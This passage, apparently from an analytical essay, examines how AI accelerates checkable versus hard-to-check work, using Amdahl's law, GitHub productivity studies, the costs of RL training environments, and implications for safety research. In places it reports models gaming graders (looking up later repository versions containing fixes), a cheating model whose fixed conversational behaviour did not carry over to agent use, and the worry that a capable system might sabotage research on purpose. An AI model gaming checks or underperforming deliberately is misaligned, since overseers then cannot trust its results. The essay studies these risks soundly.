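Mechanical checks avoid this treadmill, but they cover only part of the work. Suppose a share $p$ of working time goes on checkable tasks, which AI speeds up $s$ times, and transfer speeds up everything else $g$ times. The whole job then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-p}{g} + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. The limits from the O*NET task scores suggest trying 15% for $p$.

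| Checkable share of time | Checkable work 10 times faster, no transfer | Checkable work takes no time, no transfer | Checkable work 10 times faster, the rest 1.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.61 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 | 4.69 |

If 15% of the work is checkable, doing that part instantly saves little more time than doing it ten times faster. Speeding up only the other 85%, by about a fifth, would save as much time as doing the checkable part instantly. Modest transfer therefore matters more than any improvement in checkable work, unless the checkable share is above about three-quarters.

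The speed-up of 1.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $g$. If training directly on open-ended work would double the speed of that work, a transfer ratio of 0.5 would give a speed-up of 1.5. A ratio of 0.2, closer to the result for the one model that could already chat, would give 1.2, and the whole job would go 1.38 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that every extra unit of output needs the same mix of checkable and other work, but a firm could do more of the work that has become faster. The 15% is a share of task descriptions, which may be far from the share of hours. The speedup $s$ also has to include the time people spend deciding whether to accept the result. If a person must still read every page, drafting ten times faster may only double the overall speed.

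### What happened when code became cheap

Software offers a test, because AI has made writing code much faster but has changed other stages of the work less. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, commits (saved changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

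Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT Sloan, explains that the researchers did not estimate releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, which a count of releases misses. But Demirer and colleagues also found that the total use of new apps in four app stores did not rise, although the number of new apps did.

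They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Their estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, multiplying the code by $X$ multiplies output by

$$\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3} + \tfrac12\right)^{-1/3}$$

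Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code raises it hardly any further. The calculation assumes equal weights, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are. The estimate comes from observed behaviour rather than a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that they merged each month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Using records for 802 developers, they found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience. Output per developer approached double its old level only in April 2026, ten months after the request.

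That is more than the speed-up formula predicts if AI had only made coding faster. Microsoft's developers had spent 29% of their day writing code and fixing bugs, so making that part instantaneous would make them 1.41 times as fast overall. One explanation is that meetings and email do not have to double when code does, so the formula is wrong to assume fixed proportions. Another is that the company did less checking. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated reviews overtook human ones, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

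The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. So the lighter review may have done no harm, or it may have let through design problems that take years to appear.

Activity counts have become a poor guide to output. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but warns that this does not show how much more usable software exists.

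*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory on this kind of bottleneck. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. As the gap between these costs widens, people can afford to check a shrinking share of what AI could do. Firms then have a reason to deploy unchecked work, since they keep the profit and others bear much of the risk. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checking model may have the same blind spots as the one that did the work.

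This argument comes from a theoretical model, without measurements of either cost. Its weak point is the claim that human time limits checking. A proof assistant can remove much of that limit, as Lean did for OpenAI's August mathematics results. The theory fits work that needs human checking, such as the baker's legal memo, much better than work a machine can check, such as a sorting program.

### What practice tasks cost

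A developer can respond to these limits by buying more checkable tasks. A task is an assignment with its own grader, and the model carries it out in a training environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
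| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the normal price |

The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies of websites. Specialised startups build many of the environments. Firms that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, now sell environments too, and AI developers increasingly build their own. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products.

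The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that expensive tasks are worth the money, but the arithmetic is easy to check and only the inputs are debatable.

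Money does not seem to be the main limit. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or roughly 50 to 500 for each digital task in O*NET. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck is quality. Graders need many rounds of repair before models stop finding ways to cheat, such as looking up a later version of a code repository that contains the fix. Tasks also have to be hard but possible, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts.

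Buying an environment does not guarantee a mechanical check either. Some graders run unit tests, and others are language models with a rubric. Interviewees expect the fastest growth in office workflows such as filing expense reports, which one founder called both valuable and quantifiable. A program can check whether an expense report contains the right figures, but it will struggle to check slides made from a brief, another of the interviewees' examples.

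### Three positions

One view is that training on checkable work is enough, because the gains transfer to other work. The best experimental support comes from Huan and colleagues, who found that a model trained on mathematics also improved at science and code. In an informal online discussion of AI's progress in 2025, one defender of this view argued from everyday experience that current models explain papers and propose follow-up experiments far better than models without reinforcement learning, and that getting the same result by imitation would need an impractical amount of human writing. Another participant suggested that models learn general working practices, such as reading the documentation before writing code and running the tests afterwards.

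A participant in the same discussion guessed that training on a neighbouring checkable task takes 3 to 10 times as many samples as training on the target task itself, and added that the multiple would not be constant. The guess is still useful for estimating what transfer would cost. If a checkable task costs $1,000 and its computing $2,400, getting the same improvement through transfer would cost between about $10,000 and $34,000. Paying an expert $100 an hour to spend an hour grading each of 64 attempts in each of five training runs would cost $32,000, on top of the task and the computing. At those prices, transfer is cheaper than human grading, though only slightly at the upper end. A model judge would be much cheaper than transfer, if its grading is good enough.

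The guess is wrong if transfer levels off, because more samples then can't close the gap. Transfer seemed to level off between mathematics and conversation in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Another participant in the discussion estimated the spillover to unverified tasks at less than 10%.

**Judges and rubrics have to cover the work that mechanical checks cannot.** Gunjal and colleagues developed their rubric rewards for this purpose. The main argument for this position is that training directly on conversation has worked better than transfer from checkable work wherever researchers have compared the two. Better judges also delay the point at which over-optimisation makes the model worse, and a developer only has to stop training before then. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that point without an outside panel. They measure how much closer the model's ordinary answers have come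 to the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. In their four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

However, these studies rely entirely on other models to measure success. Stopping early also means that a developer with more computing power cannot simply use it. Mechanical checks have no comparable limit, as long as nobody finds a loophole in the specification.

**Progress stays uneven.** Karpathy expects AI to progress much faster on checkable work, and Catalini and colleagues expect wages to fall for any work that can be measured, however prestigious it was. Evidence from software supports them, since making code easier to produce led to far more commits but only somewhat more releases. Progress could be uneven even if training on checkable work partly transfers to the rest. If 15% of a job is checkable and becomes ten times faster, while the rest becomes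 1.5 times faster, the whole job speeds up 1.7 times.

The claim that progress will stay uneven is hard to defend because the boundary between checkable and uncheckable work moves as people find ways to score more kinds of work. Models have also improved quickly on GDPval, where most tasks have no mechanical check. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain why that gain doesn't count against it, or argue that checkable work improved even faster.

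### Research on AI safety

Uneven progress would matter a great deal for AI safety, because much safety research is hard to score. Suppose machines can check 60% of capabilities research and 20% of safety research, and AI makes checkable work ten times faster. Without transfer to the rest, capabilities research would go 2.17 times as fast and safety research 1.22 times as fast. These shares are invented, but capabilities research would speed up more whenever a larger share of it is checkable.

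The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* asks whether AI systems could do the research needed to make their successors safe. He separates empirical work, in which experiments give feedback, from conceptual work, such as arguing about how a system would behave in circumstances nobody can test beforehand. He expects people to evaluate empirical work about as well as they evaluate other experimental science. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because neither experiments nor proofs settle it. He hopes automated empirical research will come first and help people judge conceptual work. He also worries that a capable system might do bad research on purpose, which a weak check would not reveal.

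In an Anthropic study of August 2026, agents mitigated ten measurable failures. This work belongs on the easier side of Carlsmith's line because somebody had already decided what the failures were and how to measure them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, working on open research questions, had to make such decisions themselves and did badly at it.

Even when safety work can be scored, the score can mislead. Ordinary safety training fixed how Anthropic's cheating model behaved in conversation but not how it behaved as an agent, so an automated researcher rewarded on conversation tests would have earned full reward for that training. Developers can add tests of agents, but the score will still miss any new kind of use that comes later. Over-optimisation is particularly dangerous in safety work, because a failed safety measure may go unnoticed until the model meets a situation outside the tests.

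That leaves people to read the research, and they may be reading less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower, though that gap vanished when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Public repositories may not resemble the private ones where developers train their leading models. But if the pattern holds there, human review is shrinking fastest where AI does most of the work, and safety research has fewer mechanical checks to replace it.
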